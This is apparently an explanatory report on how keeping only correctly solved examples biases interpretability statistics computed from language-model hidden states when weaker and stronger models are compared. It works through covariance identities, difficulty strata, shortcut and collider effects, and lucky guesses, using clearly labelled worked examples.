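# Measuring model internals only on solved examples: selection bias when weaker and stronger models are compared

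## What does a statistic about a model's internals describe when only solved examples are kept?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In language models, this work often produces one number per question, such as the depth in the network at which the answer becomes readable, or how much the output changes after a researcher overwrites one internal signal. Researchers average that number over a set of questions and often, for good reasons, leave out the questions the model got wrong. This makes it harder to compare two models of different ability, because the weaker model gets fewer questions right, so its average covers a different and usually easier set of questions than the stronger model's.

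This section concerns internal-state statistics, which researchers compute from a model's activations (the values that arise inside the network as it processes a text). They differ from statistics about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The distinction matters because the closest direct measurement of the selection problem so far is about written reasoning and involves no hidden states. It appears in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026).

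### Hidden states and three ways to measure them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the hidden state. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

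h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) encodes the input token, Attn(k) is what layer k brings in from other positions in the text, and MLP(k) is the output of a block that works on each position separately. The shared vector is also called the "residual stream". After the last layer, a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top guess. The model computes all of these vectors for every text it processes, whether the guess is right or wrong.

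A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as its language, from the hidden state at one layer. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the property is decodable at that layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

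Another family of methods translates a middle layer's state into vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to that state, skipping the remaining layers. This works reasonably well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, whose states may not use the same coordinates as the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the layer's state by a matrix J(ℓ) before unembedding it. J(ℓ) is the average first-order effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change at layer ℓ on the final-layer states at the same and later positions. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

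An example from the paper shows what kind of statistic this allows. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the lens's rankings of 21, 42 and 49 separated at around layer 71. The intermediate result 21 ranked first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. A researcher could record the layer at which the answer first ranks first and average it over many sums.

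Probes and lenses only read. Activation patching intervenes, and so bears on cause. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. a clean run on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", during which the researcher saves the activations;
2. a corrupted run on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in";
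3. a patched run on the corrupted prompt, in which the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for the answer. A common way to score this uses the logit difference, LD, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

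A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

### Three filters that are easy to confuse

A sentence like "we keep only examples the model can do" may describe any of three rules. For example, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the Jacobian-lens work, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get from the web to the spider and from the spider to 8, and "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

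Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A correctness filter keeps this example if the model answers 8. A knowledge filter keeps it if the model correctly answers two separate questions, which animal spins webs and how many legs a spider has, whatever it answered to the combined question. A behaviour filter keeps it if the phenomenon under study occurred, for instance if "spider" appeared in the middle layers at all.

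These rules can disagree in both directions. A model may pass both knowledge checks and still answer 6 because it failed to join the two facts, so the knowledge filter can admit examples where the mechanism under study ran and went wrong. A model may also answer 8 without identifying the spider, since 8 is a reasonable guess for the number of legs on something that spins. The correctness filter can admit such an example even though the model took a shortcut, meaning that it reached the right answer without using the mechanism.

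Filters that select examples by the model's behaviour are even less closely tied to correctness. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers on written reasoning and related evaluations, recording which examples counted toward the final figure in each analysis. One protocol keeps pairs of prompts in which adding a hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option. If the hint is wrong, the model's answer after the hint is wrong in every pair kept. Another keeps questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, though that answer may be wrong. Describing all these filters as "filtering for success" would group together samples that have little in common.

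When models are compared, a weaker model will usually pass fewer examples through either the knowledge filter or the correctness filter. The correctness filter needs more care because it selects on the result of the computation being studied, whereas the knowledge filter selects on something the researcher tests separately. Everything below concerns the correctness filter.

### Why anyone would drop the failures

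The case for keeping only solved examples is strongest in activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to patch. A researcher can copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the clean behaviour, or copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break it. Both require the model to show the behaviour in the clean run. If the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", there is no recall of "Paris" to restore or break.

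The arithmetic of the patching score also gives researchers a reason to discard examples the model fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Now suppose the model fails on the clean prompt, and the logit differences are −0.5 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The effect is 1/0.5, or 2. A shift of one logit now scores as a 200 percent restoration, while a shift of six logits scored 75 percent. A few examples with denominators this close to zero could dominate an average, and discarding them prevents that.

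A more general reason to keep only solved examples is that successes on a well-designed task may share a mechanism, whereas failures have many causes, such as a misread question, a missing fact, or a slip in the last step. Someone who wants to describe how a model adds can reasonably start with sums it gets right.

Keeping only solved examples is not an error if the claim is limited to those examples. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the distribution of prompts it was measured on. Filtering for correct answers changes that distribution, and changes it differently for each model. A finding that component X carries the answer in model A therefore applies to the questions that A solves. This is fine as a description of A, but comparing it with the same finding for model B means comparing the two models on different sets of questions.

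The filter can also separate nearly identical cases, because correctness is all or nothing while the logit difference is continuous. Two questions may leave the model in almost the same internal state, with the right answer barely ahead on one and barely behind on the other, and the filter keeps only the first. The number of examples it drops depends partly on the scoring rule. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, averaged 49.0 percent accuracy. A strict correctness filter would discard about half of that data.

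### What is there to measure on a failed example

Whether dropping failures was necessary depends on what the statistic does on them, and there are three situations.

Sometimes the statistic is also defined on the unsolved examples, and the researcher simply left them out. For example, a probe for the language of a passage can be scored whether or not the model answers correctly, because the passage has a language and the model has a hidden state either way. The researcher had to run the model on each example to find out whether it was right, and that forward pass produced the hidden states. Leaving the unsolved examples out of the average is therefore a choice, and it is easy to reverse. (Patching takes more compute, since each component needs a further run.) Pan and Pan designed their experiments on written reasoning so that they could measure unsolved examples too. They used arithmetic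 tasks in which a program can work out the correct answer after the problem is edited, so they could score the model's reaction to the edit even where its original answer was wrong. They advise using all examples whenever the measure is available on all of them. This advice doesn't depend on the measure being taken from text, so it also applies to hidden states.

Other statistics can be computed on failed examples but mean something different there. One is the layer from which the model's top guess no longer changes. Every example has such a layer, but it marks where the model settled on the right answer in a solved example and where it settled on a mistake in a failed one. Averaging the two together makes sense if the research question is when the model commits to an answer, but probably not if the question is when it has solved the problem. The patching score can also change meaning on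 failures. A model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "France", which a strict rule marks as wrong, while still scoring "Paris" far above "Rome". The patching effect is then well behaved and informative about recall of the city. If "Rome" scores higher than "Paris", the formula still returns a number, but that number doesn't reflect successful recall.

Finally, the statistic may be undefined for some examples. The layer at which the correct answer first ranks top has no value if the answer never ranks top. With the logit lens, every solved example has such a layer, at least when the answer is a single token and the model outputs its top guess, because the lens at the final layer gives the model's output. Failures often have no such layer, though some do, since the correct answer can rank top for a few middle layers and then be overtaken. A researcher can assign the missing examples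 a value, such as the last layer, but that is a convention, and the average will depend on it. Because the filter is built into the definition of the statistic, a reader may not notice it.

### Terms

For each of n examples, let c be 1 if the model solves it and 0 otherwise, and let a be the value of the internal-state statistic on that example.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved set | the examples a given model answers correctly under a stated scoring rule | all examples with c = 1 |
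| Coverage | the share of all examples that enter the model's statistic after filtering | (examples kept) / n |
| Solved-only value | the statistic averaged over the solved set | sum of a·c / sum of c |
| All-example value | the statistic averaged over every example, solved or not | sum of a / n |
| Selection gap | the difference that the filter makes | solved-only value − all-example value |

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 questions, and its top guess settles at layer 24 on average over those 120 and at layer 27 over all 200. The 80 failures must then average layer 31.5. Coverage is 0.6, and the selection gap is −3 layers. When correctness is the only filter, coverage equals the model's accuracy. Any further filter lowers coverage, so a paper that reports accuracy has not necessarily reported coverage.

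Coverage has a similar meaning in selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), for example, plots accuracy against coverage, the share of examples retained. In work on repeated sampling, coverage instead means the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports coverage of 1.00 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of school mathematics problems with up to 10,000 samples each, although the model's most frequent answer was right on only 87 percent of the problems.

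The selection gap belongs to one model on one set of examples, and its size depends on how the statistic and success vary together. If two models have the same gap, it cancels when a researcher subtracts one solved-only value from the other. Otherwise

difference in solved-only values = difference in all-example values + difference in selection gaps

and the left-hand side, which is the only part that a solved-only study reports, doesn't reveal how much of it comes from either term on the right.

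## How can leaving out failures change the number?

Dropping the failures shifts a model's average when the statistic tends to be higher or lower on failed examples than on solved ones. Short algebra gives the size of the shift for any statistic and any model, but it doesn't explain why solved and failed examples might differ. The failed examples may be harder, or the model may have reached some right answers by a shortcut or a lucky guess. Any of these can make two similar models look different.

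### The gap as a covariance

Let Y be the internal-state statistic on an example, and let C be 1 if the model solves the example and 0 if it doesn't. (These are the a and c of the earlier definitions.) Write E[·] for an average over all examples, so that E[Y] is the all-example value and E[C] = P(C = 1) is the share solved. The product YC equals Y on a solved example and 0 on a failed one, which makes the solved-only value E[YC] / E[C]. Subtracting the all-example value gives

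selection gap = E[YC] / E[C] − E[Y]

= (E[YC] − E[Y]·E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(Y, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(Y, C), is the average of the product YC minus the product of the averages of Y and C. It is positive when Y tends to be higher on solved examples than on unsolved ones, and negative when Y tends to be lower.

Pan and Pan derive this identity for written reasoning, where their Y records whether the model's answer changes correctly after an edit to the problem. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give the same identity for surveys, with "is in the sample" in place of "is solved". The identity also holds for a number computed from hidden states, because the derivation isn't specific to text or people and assumes nothing about causes or distributions. However, Y must exist for every example, including failures.

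An equivalent form is easier to picture:

selection gap = (1 − P(C = 1)) × (mean of Y on solved examples − mean of Y on failed examples)

For the earlier example of 200 questions, this gives 0.4 × (24 − 31.5) = −3 layers, as before.

The gap is therefore zero if the model solves everything, if Y is the same on every example, or if Y has the same mean on solved and failed examples. Otherwise the gap has the same sign as the difference between those two means. A zero gap shows only that leaving out failures doesn't change the mean. Suppose Y is 2 on every solved example, while half of the failures have Y = 1 and half have Y = 3. All the means are 2 and the gap is zero, but the filter has removed all the variation in Y.

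*Cov(Y, C)* is hard to compare between models because its size depends on the units of Y and on the accuracy. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a commentary on errors in large surveys, sets out a version due to the statistician Meng that separates these ingredients:

selection gap = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and C, f is the coverage, and σ is the standard deviation of Y over all examples. The square root is 1/3 at a coverage of 0.9, 1 at a coverage of 0.5, and 3 at a coverage of 0.1. Since a correlation can't exceed 1 in size, a model that solves 90 percent of the examples has a gap of at most a third of a standard deviation. A model that solves 10 percent could have a gap of up to three standard deviations, though the gap will be small if ρ is close to zero.

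A bigger benchmark doesn't help either. Kim and Wang compare the identity with the case where items are sampled at random. The expected squared error is then (1 − f)σ² divided by the number of items kept, so it shrinks as the sample grows. When inclusion is correlated with Y, the error instead approaches a level set by ρ, f and σ. Running two models on ten times as many questions would narrow the error bars around their solved-only values but leave the gaps about the same size.

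### Splitting the gap by difficulty

The covariance mixes two things: solved examples may come from easier groups, and they may differ from failures of the same difficulty. To separate these, a researcher can sort the examples into difficulty strata, groups that are equally hard by a measure fixed before the model is run. With D for an example's stratum, the law of total covariance gives

Cov(Y, C) = Cov(E[Y | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(Y, C | D)]

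The first term compares strata: does the average of Y rise or fall from one stratum to the next along with the share solved? The second averages the covariance found inside each stratum. Dividing both by P(C = 1) turns them into two parts of the gap, which can be written more concretely:

between-strata part = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the solved set − its share of all examples) × (mean of Y in the stratum)

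within-strata part = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the solved set) × (selection gap inside the stratum)

The between-strata part comes from a change in the mix of examples. A researcher can compute it directly from each stratum's mean and the number of examples the model solved in that stratum. The within-strata part remains even if the mix doesn't change.

This split is exact for any choice of strata, but the size of each part depends on that choice. If the difficulty measure is crude, a stratum labelled "hard" will contain some fairly easy problems, and the model will tend to solve those. Part of the difficulty effect then appears within the stratum. Pan and Pan obtained noticeably different shares from two difficulty measures applied to the same records, and they treat the split as descriptive, not causal. The parts can also have opposite signs, so a small total gap can consist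 of two larger ones that partly cancel.

Within a stratum, Y can differ between successes and failures even if the model uses no distinct shortcut. On two equally hard sums, the model may compute the intermediate result correctly for one and get it slightly wrong for the other, and so answer only the first correctly. Y then differs between the two because Y and success both depend on how well the computation went.

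### Hard problems drop out of the weaker model's average

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, and Y is the number of intermediate results a lens can read from the hidden states. Harder problems take more steps, so Y is 1 on every easy problem, 2 on every medium one and 4 on every hard one. Y is the same for both models, whether or not they solve the problem.

| Difficulty | Y in both models | Solved by the strong model | Solved by the weak model |
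|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Medium | 2 | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Hard | 4 | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The strong model's solved set has 265 problems and a mean of (95 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 80 × 4) / 265 = 2.25. The weak model's solved set has 135 problems and a mean of (90 × 1 + 40 × 2 + 5 × 4) / 135 = 1.41.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.88 | 0.45 |
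| All-example value | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Solved-only value | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| Selection gap | −0.09 | −0.93 |
| Variance of Y, all examples | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Variance of Y, solved set | 1.51 | 0.46 |

A researcher who reported only the solved-only values would conclude that the strong model computes about 60 percent more intermediate results than the weak one, even though the two models compute the same number on every problem. Because Y is constant within each stratum, the entire gap comes from the different mix of strata in each model's solved set. Easy problems make up a third of the benchmark but two thirds of the weak model's solved set, and hard problems make up less than 4 percent of that set.

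Suppose also that the strong model solves everything the weak one does. On those 135 shared problems, Y averages 1.41 for both models. The strong model's higher mean comes entirely from the 130 problems only it solves (5 easy, 50 medium and 75 hard), where Y averages 3.12.

The weak model's gap is more than ten times the strong model's, and the correlation form shows why. The correlation between Y and success is −0.67 in the weak model and −0.19 in the strong one, a ratio of about 3.5. The coverage factor is 1.11 in the weak model and 0.36 in the strong one, a ratio of about 3. So the weak model fails more often, and its failures are more concentrated among hard problems. If the weak model had solved 45 problems at each level, its coverage would still be 0.45, but its gap would be zero.

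The fall in variance also causes problems. The weak model looks more uniform than the strong one on its solved set, and a reader might mistake this for a fact about how the model works. Correlations between Y and other properties, such as problem length, will usually be weaker in a sample where Y hardly varies. The usual error bars are also misleading. The standard error of the mean is about 0.06 for the weak model and 0.08 for the strong one, even though the weak model has half as many examples. An ordinary significance test puts the two means nearly nine standard errors apart. The solved sets do have different means, but the test can't distinguish a difference between the models from a difference between the problems they solved.

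Difficulty can also hide or reverse a real difference. Suppose the weak model's Y is 25 percent higher than the strong model's on every problem, so that it is 1.25, 2.5 and 5 at the three levels. Its all-example value is then higher than the strong model's (2.92 against 2.33), but its solved-only value is lower (1.76 against 2.25). The weak model's Y would have to be about 60 percent higher on every problem for the two solved-only values to be equal.

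In this example Y rises with difficulty, so selection lowers the average. For a statistic that falls with difficulty, such as how accurately a probe reads some property, the gap would usually be positive. Pan and Pan prove a version of this for written reasoning. If both accuracy and the rate of correct responses to an edit fall as tasks get harder, the solved-only value is too high. Their proof assumes that accuracy and this rate are unrelated among tasks of equal difficulty. The invented example satisfies the corresponding assumption because Y is constant within each stratum. Real data may not satisfy it, and then the other part of the split also matters.

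### Shortcuts among equally hard problems

Now suppose that a benchmark's problems are all equally hard. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model can use the mechanism under study, M, which forms the intermediate result "spider", or a shortcut, S, which goes from "spins" to 8 without identifying the animal. Let Y be 1 if M runs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a model succeeds exactly when at least one of M and S is available, and that the two are independent, so having one on a given question doesn't change the chance of having the other.

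Model A has P(M) = 0.5 and P(S) = 0.5, so it succeeds on 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the questions. M runs on 50 percent of the questions, all of them successes, so the share of successes that use M is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. Model B has P(M) = 0.2 and no shortcut, so it succeeds on 20 percent of the questions and uses M in all of those successes, a share of 1.0. A uses the mechanism two and a half times as often as B over all questions, but a smaller share of its successes use it.

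The selection gap is 0.17 for A and 0.8 for B. For both models, the filter keeps every question on which M ran, but it removes different shares of the other questions. For A, it keeps half of them because the shortcut worked, so the odds of finding M rise only from 1:1 to 2:1. For B, it removes all of them, so M ran on every question that remains. The same will be true of any model that succeeds only through M, however rarely M runs.

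Success in model A is an example of a collider, a variable with two causes. Restricting data to one value of a collider can make its causes look related when they aren't. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) illustrates this with guests who develop a fever after a party. Some ate tainted sandwiches and some already had the flu, two unrelated causes. But among the guests with fever, anyone who didn't eat the sandwiches must have had the flu, so the two causes look negatively related.

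The same happens among A's successes, where M ran every time the shortcut was unavailable but only half the time when it was available. A researcher who examined only solved questions could conclude that the shortcut suppresses M, even though over all questions M runs half the time with or without the shortcut. Model B doesn't have this problem because its shortcut never varies. Its gap is larger because M is its only way to succeed.

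Colliders don't always produce a negative association. Write π10 for the probability of success when M runs and S is absent, π01 for the reverse, π11 for both and π00 for neither. For two independent causes, Nguyen and colleagues show that the association among successes has the sign of

π00·π11 − π10·π01

In the example this is 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1. It would be zero if each cause multiplied the probability of success by the same factor whether or not the other was present, for instance if the probability were 0.1 with neither cause, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. It is positive when the two causes together multiply the probability by more than the product of their separate factors.

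#### Pan and Pan's formula for the shortcut gap

Pan and Pan work out how large a gap this route can produce, again for written reasoning. In their model, p is the share of tasks on which a language model relies on its written reasoning, and s is the share on which it has a shortcut. With the π's now referring to reliance in place of M, the chances of success with and without reliance are

g1 = (1 − s)·π10 + s·π11

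g0 = (1 − s)·π00 + s·π01

and the gap is

selection gap = p(1 − p)(g1 − g0) / (p·g1 + (1 − p)·g0)

The formula applies within one difficulty stratum and assumes that reliance and shortcuts are independent there. It also assumes "strict reliance", meaning that the model's answer changes correctly after an edit if and only if it was relying on the written reasoning. Under that assumption, the value over all examples is p. The gap is positive when reliance makes success more likely (g1 > g0) and negative when it makes success less likely.

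With M in place of reliance, the formula reproduces the example. Model A has p = 0.5, g1 = 1 and g0 = 0.5, which gives 0.125 / 0.75 = 0.17. Model B has p = 0.2, g1 = 1 and g0 = 0, which gives 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. For hidden states, the equivalent of strict reliance is a statistic that equals 1 whenever the mechanism runs and 0 otherwise. A patching effect rarely meets this condition. It takes intermediate values, and it can be low even when the mechanism ran, if another component would have supplied the same information.

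When strict reliance doesn't hold, the paper uses a more general version that replaces Y and C with their probabilities given reliance and shortcut use. This version also assumes that success and the response to an edit are unrelated within each combination of reliance and shortcut use. The paper's own causal model doesn't guarantee this, because whether the written reasoning is correct affects both the original answer and the response to the edit. The plain covariance identity doesn't need this assumption.

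#### When the ranking reverses

Take two models, L and H, where L relies less on the mechanism than H does (p_L < p_H). The two share the same four probabilities π but may differ in how often they have shortcuts. Under strict reliance, Pan and Pan show that L has the higher solved-only value if and only if

p_L·(1 − p_H)·g1_L·g0_H > p_H·(1 − p_L)·g1_H·g0_L

The condition is simpler in terms of odds. Filtering for success multiplies the odds that the mechanism ran by g1/g0. L starts with lower odds than H, so the ranking reverses when L's multiplier is large enough to raise its filtered odds above H's.

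In the example, L is model B and H is model A. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the right-hand side is 0, so the ranking reverses. The ranking can also reverse when model B has some working shortcuts. If B had one on a share s of questions, the right-hand side would be 0.4s, and the ranking would still reverse as long as s was below 12.5 percent.

The conditions for a reversal depend on which model has more shortcuts. In the worked example, the model that uses the mechanism less also has fewer shortcuts, and the reversal requires no unusual conditions. If that model instead has more shortcuts, a reversal requires π11·π00 > π10·π01. The same comparison gives the sign of the collider association in Nguyen and colleagues' result, so in this case the two causes must look positively related among successes.

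Pan and Pan give an example of that harder case. One model relies on its reasoning on 45 percent of tasks and has shortcuts on 90 percent, while another relies on its reasoning on 70 percent and has shortcuts on 1 percent. The solved-only values are 0.504 for the first and 0.308 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. But this reversal depends on reasoning without a shortcut succeeding only once in a thousand tries (π10 = 0.001), less often than having neither (π00 = 0.05). Pan and Pan held the second model fixed and tried 39,999 versions of the first. The ranking reversed in 40.6 percent of them at π10 = 0.001 and 3.6 percent at π10 = 0.05, but in only 3 versions at π10 = 0.1 and 6 at π10 = 0.2.

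These counts suggest that a reversal is rare under ordinary conditions, but they mostly cover the harder kind of reversal. In the simpler kind, the model with the higher reliance also has the shortcuts. That kind had almost no chance to appear, because the fixed model has shortcuts on only 1 percent of tasks and hardly any of the versions tried could have fewer.

In the special case used in the worked example, M and S each always succeed, and having neither always fails. Pan and Pan show that the gap then shrinks as shortcuts become more common, and that for a fixed rate of shortcuts, s, it is largest when accuracy equals √s. With shortcuts on a quarter of the tasks, the gap peaks at 33 percentage points when accuracy is 50 percent and falls to about 21 points when accuracy is 32.5 percent. So the weaker of two models doesn't always have the larger gap. Without shortcuts, the gap is 1 minus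 the accuracy, so it grows steadily as models get weaker.

The special case doesn't show how often real models behave this way. It predicts gaps more than six times as large as those Pan and Pan measured, and they detected no shortcut use in their main runs.

### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. A weak model that reliably answers 20 percent of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest scores 20 + 80/4 = 40 percent, so half of its right answers are guesses. A strong model that reliably answers 80 percent correctly and guesses on the rest scores 80 + 20/4 = 85 percent, and only about 6 percent of its right answers are guesses.

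The correctness filter is meant to keep only examples where the model did the thing under study. It mostly does this for the strong model, but half of the weak model's solved examples are correct guesses. Suppose that in both models the answer becomes readable at layer 20 when the model knows it and at layer 32 when it guesses. The average over solved examples is then layer 26 for the weak model and layer 20.7 for the strong one. The weak model would appear to take about five layers longer to retrieve a fact, even though it is just as fast on the facts it knows.

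A guess counts as a shortcut in the broad sense, because it reaches the right answer without the mechanism. In Pan and Pan's notation, it makes π00 equal to 1/4 instead of 0. Guessing needs no special ability, and its success rate depends on the number of options. With four options, keeping only correct answers multiplies by 4 the odds that the model knew the answer. This factor is the same for both models, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 in the weak one and from 4:1 to 16:1 in the strong one. Uniform guessing therefore can't reverse the order of the two shares, although it can distort the difference between them.

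Examiners have long corrected for guessing with negative marking, which deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with n options, so that a random guess earns nothing on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this and other marking schemes from education on 31 language models, because plain accuracy can't distinguish lucky guesses from understanding. In the example, the weak model's 40 right and 60 wrong answers would score 40 − 60/3 = 20, and the strong model's 85 right and 15 wrong would score 85 − 15/3 = 80. These scores match the percentages of questions to which each model actually knows the answer.

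The correction works only for the total. A researcher can tell that about half of the weak model's right answers were guesses, but not which ones, and so can't remove them from the solved set. Negative marking also lets the model decline to answer, which could in principle prevent the guesses, but models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In the same tests, strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older and weaker open model, often did. Filtering on abstention would therefore add a second selection that also differs between models.

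Asking a question in several altered forms gives some information about individual answers. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) took 1,273 five-option questions from US medical licensing exams and made 26 versions of each. They shuffled the options, replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", or paired the right option with a single wrong one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 85 percent of the original questions correctly and got every version right on 73 percent of them. For BioMistral, a small medical model, the figures were 38 and 11 percent.

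So at most about 86 percent of GPT-4o's right answers were stable across all versions, and at most 29 percent of BioMistral's, as we would expect if some right answers were guesses. The pattern is less clear for two other small medical models, MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3. They had almost the same accuracy, 74 and 73 percent, but got every version right on 18 and 31 percent of the questions, respectively. Their solved sets are nearly equal in size but may be quite different in quality.

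A model can know an answer and still get some versions of the question wrong. If it had a 5 percent chance of error on each version, independently, it would get all 26 right only about a quarter of the time. Requiring 26 out of 26 therefore misclassifies many known answers as guesses. Cavalin and colleagues also report looser thresholds. Requiring only 80 percent of versions to be correct narrows the gap between strong and weak models but doesn't close it. GPT-4o meets that threshold on 84 percent of questions, MedLlama3 on 49 percent and BioMistral on 33 percent.

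Guessing is less of a concern when the model has to produce a number or an expression, but a bad argument can still lead to the right answer. The evidence on this concerns written reasoning, not hidden states. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found fallacious steps behind some right answers in olympiad mathematics, so it measures accuracy separately from the share of right answers that come with a fully correct solution.

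*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared four models on 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. GPT-5 therefore solved 25 questions soundly and o4-mini only 13, although their totals of right answers differ by only four. This pattern would damage a comparison of solved sets, because the lower-scoring model's set also contains more bad examples. Rates of flawed reasoning should be lower on an ordinary benchmark, since the researchers picked questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only by flawed reasoning.

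There is also some reason to think that treating every success with flawed reasoning as lucky overstates luck. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 written traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the right answer. One of those questions asked, among other things, whether a parameter of a violin model goes up or down when a mute is on the bridge, which is easy to get right by chance. The exact proportions mean little with only 24 traces, but a researcher who discarded every success with an error in its trace would probably discard many sound ones.

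### Guessing can hide the effect of difficulty

These routes can occur together, and one can hide another. If the 300 problems of varying difficulty in the earlier example were multiple-choice with four options, the weak model could still solve 90 easy, 40 medium and 5 hard problems, and it would guess on the rest. Guessing would add, on average, 2.5 correct answers on the easy problems, 15 on the medium ones and 23.75 on the hard ones.

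The model's coverage rises from 0.45 to 0.59. If Y still depends only on difficulty, its solved-only value rises from 1.41 to 1.80 and its selection gap shrinks from −0.93 to −0.53. The measurement looks better by both coverage and the gap because the solved set now resembles the whole benchmark more closely, even though the model knows how to solve only 5 of the roughly 29 hard problems in that set.

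## Do internal-state statistics really change with difficulty and success?

The invented examples so far relied on the assumption that a statistic rises with difficulty, or that it differs between solved and failed examples. Measurements on real networks support the first assumption fairly well, although in some of them response length explains much of the pattern. There is less evidence for the second. Most of the studies below show only that a statistic varies with difficulty, which is necessary for a selection gap but doesn't show that one exists.

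### How late the answer settles

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found evidence that harder examples take more layers in image classifiers. At each layer, they guessed an image's class from the training images with the most similar hidden states. They defined the image's "prediction depth" as the first layer from which this guess matches the network's final output and stays the same. Images with a greater prediction depth tended to be learned later in training and classified less accurately.

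Prediction depth is also defined for wrong answers. Since accuracy fell with depth, averaging over only the correctly classified images should underestimate the mean depth across all images. Baldock and colleagues were studying difficulty rather than this bias, so its size remains an open question.

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tests this in small models that apply the same block of layers several times, so depth is the number of passes. The models were trained on arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations and six passes. After each pass, the hidden state was converted into probabilities over possible answers. The entropy of these probabilities is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Entropy stayed higher for more passes on expressions with more operations. The rank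 correlation between the number of operations and the entropy, averaged over passes and three training runs, was 1.00 under one training scheme and 0.98 under another. Correlations this high are plausible only if entropy was averaged over expressions with the same number of operations, so individual expressions may well not follow the trend.

The distance that the hidden state moved in each pass correlated with difficulty much less reliably, at 0.35 ± 0.48 and 0.69 ± 0.34 under the same two schemes. Under the first scheme, the spread between runs is larger than the average, so some runs may show no relation at all. Both statistics come from the same hidden states, so a researcher can't assume that a new statistic varies with difficulty just because a related one does.

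Popescu and colleagues didn't separate solved from failed expressions. One of their models reached 100.0 percent test accuracy after six passes, so its selection gap is practically zero, however strongly entropy varies with difficulty. Models that learned their own stopping rule also tended to stop later on harder expressions, and one of these reached only about 76 percent accuracy. Filtering for correct answers could therefore lower its average stopping depth, but the results show only that the precondition for this effect is met.

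A similar kind of settling can be measured in written reasoning, without using hidden states. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at successive points, sampled continuations from each point, and counted how often each final answer appeared. They define commitment time as the earliest point, expressed as a fraction of the reasoning, after which one answer's probability stays at or above a chosen threshold, such as 80 percent.

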